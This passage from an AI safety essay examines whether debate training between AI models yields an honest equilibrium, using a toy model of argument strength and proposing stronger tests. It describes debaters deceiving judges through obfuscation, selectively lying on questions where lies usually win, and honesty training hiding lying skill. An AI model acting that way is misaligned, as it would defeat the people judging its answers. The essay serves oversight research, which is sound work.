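The persuasion results bear mainly on the second claim. Buhl and colleagues cited them as evidence that debate improves accuracy when debaters have information the judge lacks, but noted in 2025 that this had not carried over to other tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has since reported that untrained critics helped some judges on code and logic, but it describes this as a test of a narrower prerequisite for debate, which is that the judge's verdicts become more accurate.

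Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), discusses debate but doesn't infer an honest equilibrium from the persuasion results. It describes Arnesen and colleagues' 4-point gain as modest and leaves open whether lies are harder to defend than to refute. Its reasons for optimism about debate are mainly theoretical. Khan and colleagues were also cautious in 2024, saying only that training models to win debates "may produce more truthful outcomes".

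### A toy model in which persuasion does nothing for honesty

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the contrast can arise without any growing reward for honesty. Suppose that the strength of an argument is

$$\text{strength}=\text{merit}+r+\text{noise}$$

Merit is 0.5 for a true answer and −0.5 for a false one. Rhetoric, $r$, is the same for both sides and increases with persuasion training. The noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge believes a lone consultant if the strength of the consultant's argument is above zero. In a debate, the judge picks the stronger argument.

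If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that the noise is below $x$, judge accuracy is

$$\alpha_{\text{consultancy}}=\tfrac12\left[\Phi(0.5+r)+\Phi(0.5-r)\right],\qquad \alpha_{\text{debate}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.76$$

Rhetoric drops out of the formula for debate because it strengthens both arguments equally.

| Rhetoric $r$ | Judge believes a true consultant | Judge believes a false consultant | Consultancy accuracy | Debate accuracy |
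|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 1 | 93% | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| 2 | 99% | 93% | 53% | 76% |

Consultancy gets worse because every argument becomes more convincing while the judge's standard stays the same. By the last row, the judge believes the consultant 96% of the time, so the arithmetic limit on consultancy keeps accuracy low. If the judge raised its standard by $r$, accuracy would stay at 69%.

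In this model, debate usefully cancels out any persuasiveness that both sides share. For a consultant free to choose its side, training cuts the advantage of telling the truth from 38 points to 6. In debate, the true side wins 76% of the time both before and after training, so training doesn't increase the reward for honesty.

If truth's advantage grew, judges' accuracy in debate would rise. For accuracy to rise from 76% to 80%, the gap in merit would have to grow from 1 to about 1.19, or the noise would have to shrink by about 16%. The evidence for honesty therefore comes from the rises in debate accuracy that Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024, not from the consultancy results. The flat results from Anthropic in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2026 don't add to that evidence.

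Lying becomes the better strategy in this model if the liar learns a trick, such as obfuscation, that adds more than 1 to the strength of false arguments but doesn't help an honest debater. If the trick adds 1.5, debate accuracy falls to 36%.

### From rising accuracy to an equilibrium

In the experiments where accuracy rose, the researchers made one debater defend the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues wanted a game in which neither debater has to lie, because both choose what to argue and may even agree. They still assigned sides in their image experiment, because doing so can show whether a lie beats the truth. It can show this only if the lying debater argues as well as it can.

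*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they already held, although their arguments for the opposite side could be of higher quality. The paper treats the difference in persuasiveness as evidence that lies are harder to defend. But honesty training could also explain the difference, by making the models worse at lying. If poor lying accounted for 0.4 of the merit gap in the toy model, further training that removed this weakness would lower debate accuracy from 76% to 66%.

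The debaters had also not reached an equilibrium, since Arnesen and colleagues expected further training to increase their gain. No one trained a new opponent to look for the final model's weaknesses. Michael and colleagues had raised the possibility that the best play on both sides could end in a stalemate because the arguments would be too complex for the judge.

Google DeepMind's debaters seemed to stop improving in its 2026 cross-play test, which is consistent with a local equilibrium. But the test matched only copies of the debaters from the same training run, so it could not reveal a strategy that neither player had found. By then, the critic also rarely conceded that a solution was correct, so if this was an equilibrium, it was not one in which both players argued honestly.

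Lying can also win on some questions even when judges' average accuracy is high. Suppose a dishonest debater wins 15% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 90% of the time on the rest. The judge is right in 77.5% of debates, about the same as the average that Arnesen and colleagues reported. But a debater that could recognise the difficult tenth and choose its side would lie on those questions and usually win. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) similarly argue that good average performance can hide systematic failures in AI systems that check other models' answers. They instead look for a limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses.

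Researchers could repeat each debate many times to look for questions on which lying is the better strategy. On those questions, the wrong side would win most of the debates. If the wrong side's wins are just noise, the correct side would still win most of the debates on every question.

### The best case for partial evidence

The rise in debate accuracy is still some evidence of an honest equilibrium. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded their debaters only for winning, so if training had improved false arguments more than true ones, accuracy should have fallen. It rose, as one would expect if a better search for evidence helps the true side more.

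Models that chose their own answers also provide some evidence. Wells et al. and Google DeepMind both trained proposers in 2026 that became better at mathematics, so the training evidently rewarded correct solutions. Google DeepMind's proposer went back to solving the problems even when told to mislead, but it also did so without a critic.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues called their upward trend "some evidence" that judges become more accurate as debaters become more capable. That seems right for tasks with a hidden text and verified quotations. The result is harder to extend to debaters who reason better than the judge. As Google DeepMind's 2025 paper points out, hiding a text doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas future systems may also reason better and be more persuasive than the people judging them.

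### Stronger tests

A more direct test would let debaters choose their answers during training. In their 2024 work on open debate, Kenton and colleagues only relabelled existing debates, so their results could not show what a model learns to choose. Researchers could start one set of debaters from an ordinary model and another from a model trained to defend wrong answers. If training leads to honesty, both sets should end up choosing the answers they have most reason to believe. A matching pair of runs without an opponent would show how much debate contributed. The rules would also have to cover cases where both debaters choose the same answer, which was a problem for Wells and colleagues.

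After training, researchers could freeze the final debater and train a fresh opponent to beat it. Buhl and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which one debater keeps training while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't overlooking much. To test whether honesty is the best strategy, the frozen debater should defend correct answers and the opponent wrong ones. The opponent should start from a different model, so that it doesn't share the frozen debater's blind spots, and have a larger training budget than the original debaters. If the opponent wins more than half its debates on any recognisable group of questions, honesty is not the best strategy on those questions. If it doesn't, the result holds only for the strategies the opponent explored.

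Much longer training against a fixed judge would help show whether an early rise in the judge's accuracy lasts. Wells and colleagues' judge became less accurate after about 50 steps in one run, while Google DeepMind's judge stayed accurate with a limit on the critic's words. Future runs should gradually relax any word limit and continue well past the point where the debaters seem to stop improving. They should also report how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, since overall accuracy depends partly on how many answers are correct.

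It would help to explain any further rise if researchers compared debate throughout training with double consultancy, where the judge also reads a case for each answer. In the toy model, accuracy is 76% in both formats because shared rhetoric cancels out. A gap that widens with training would therefore have to come from something else, such as the replies or training against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues found some evidence of a widening gap, but only with one small model, so the comparison needs repeating with stronger models and several training runs.
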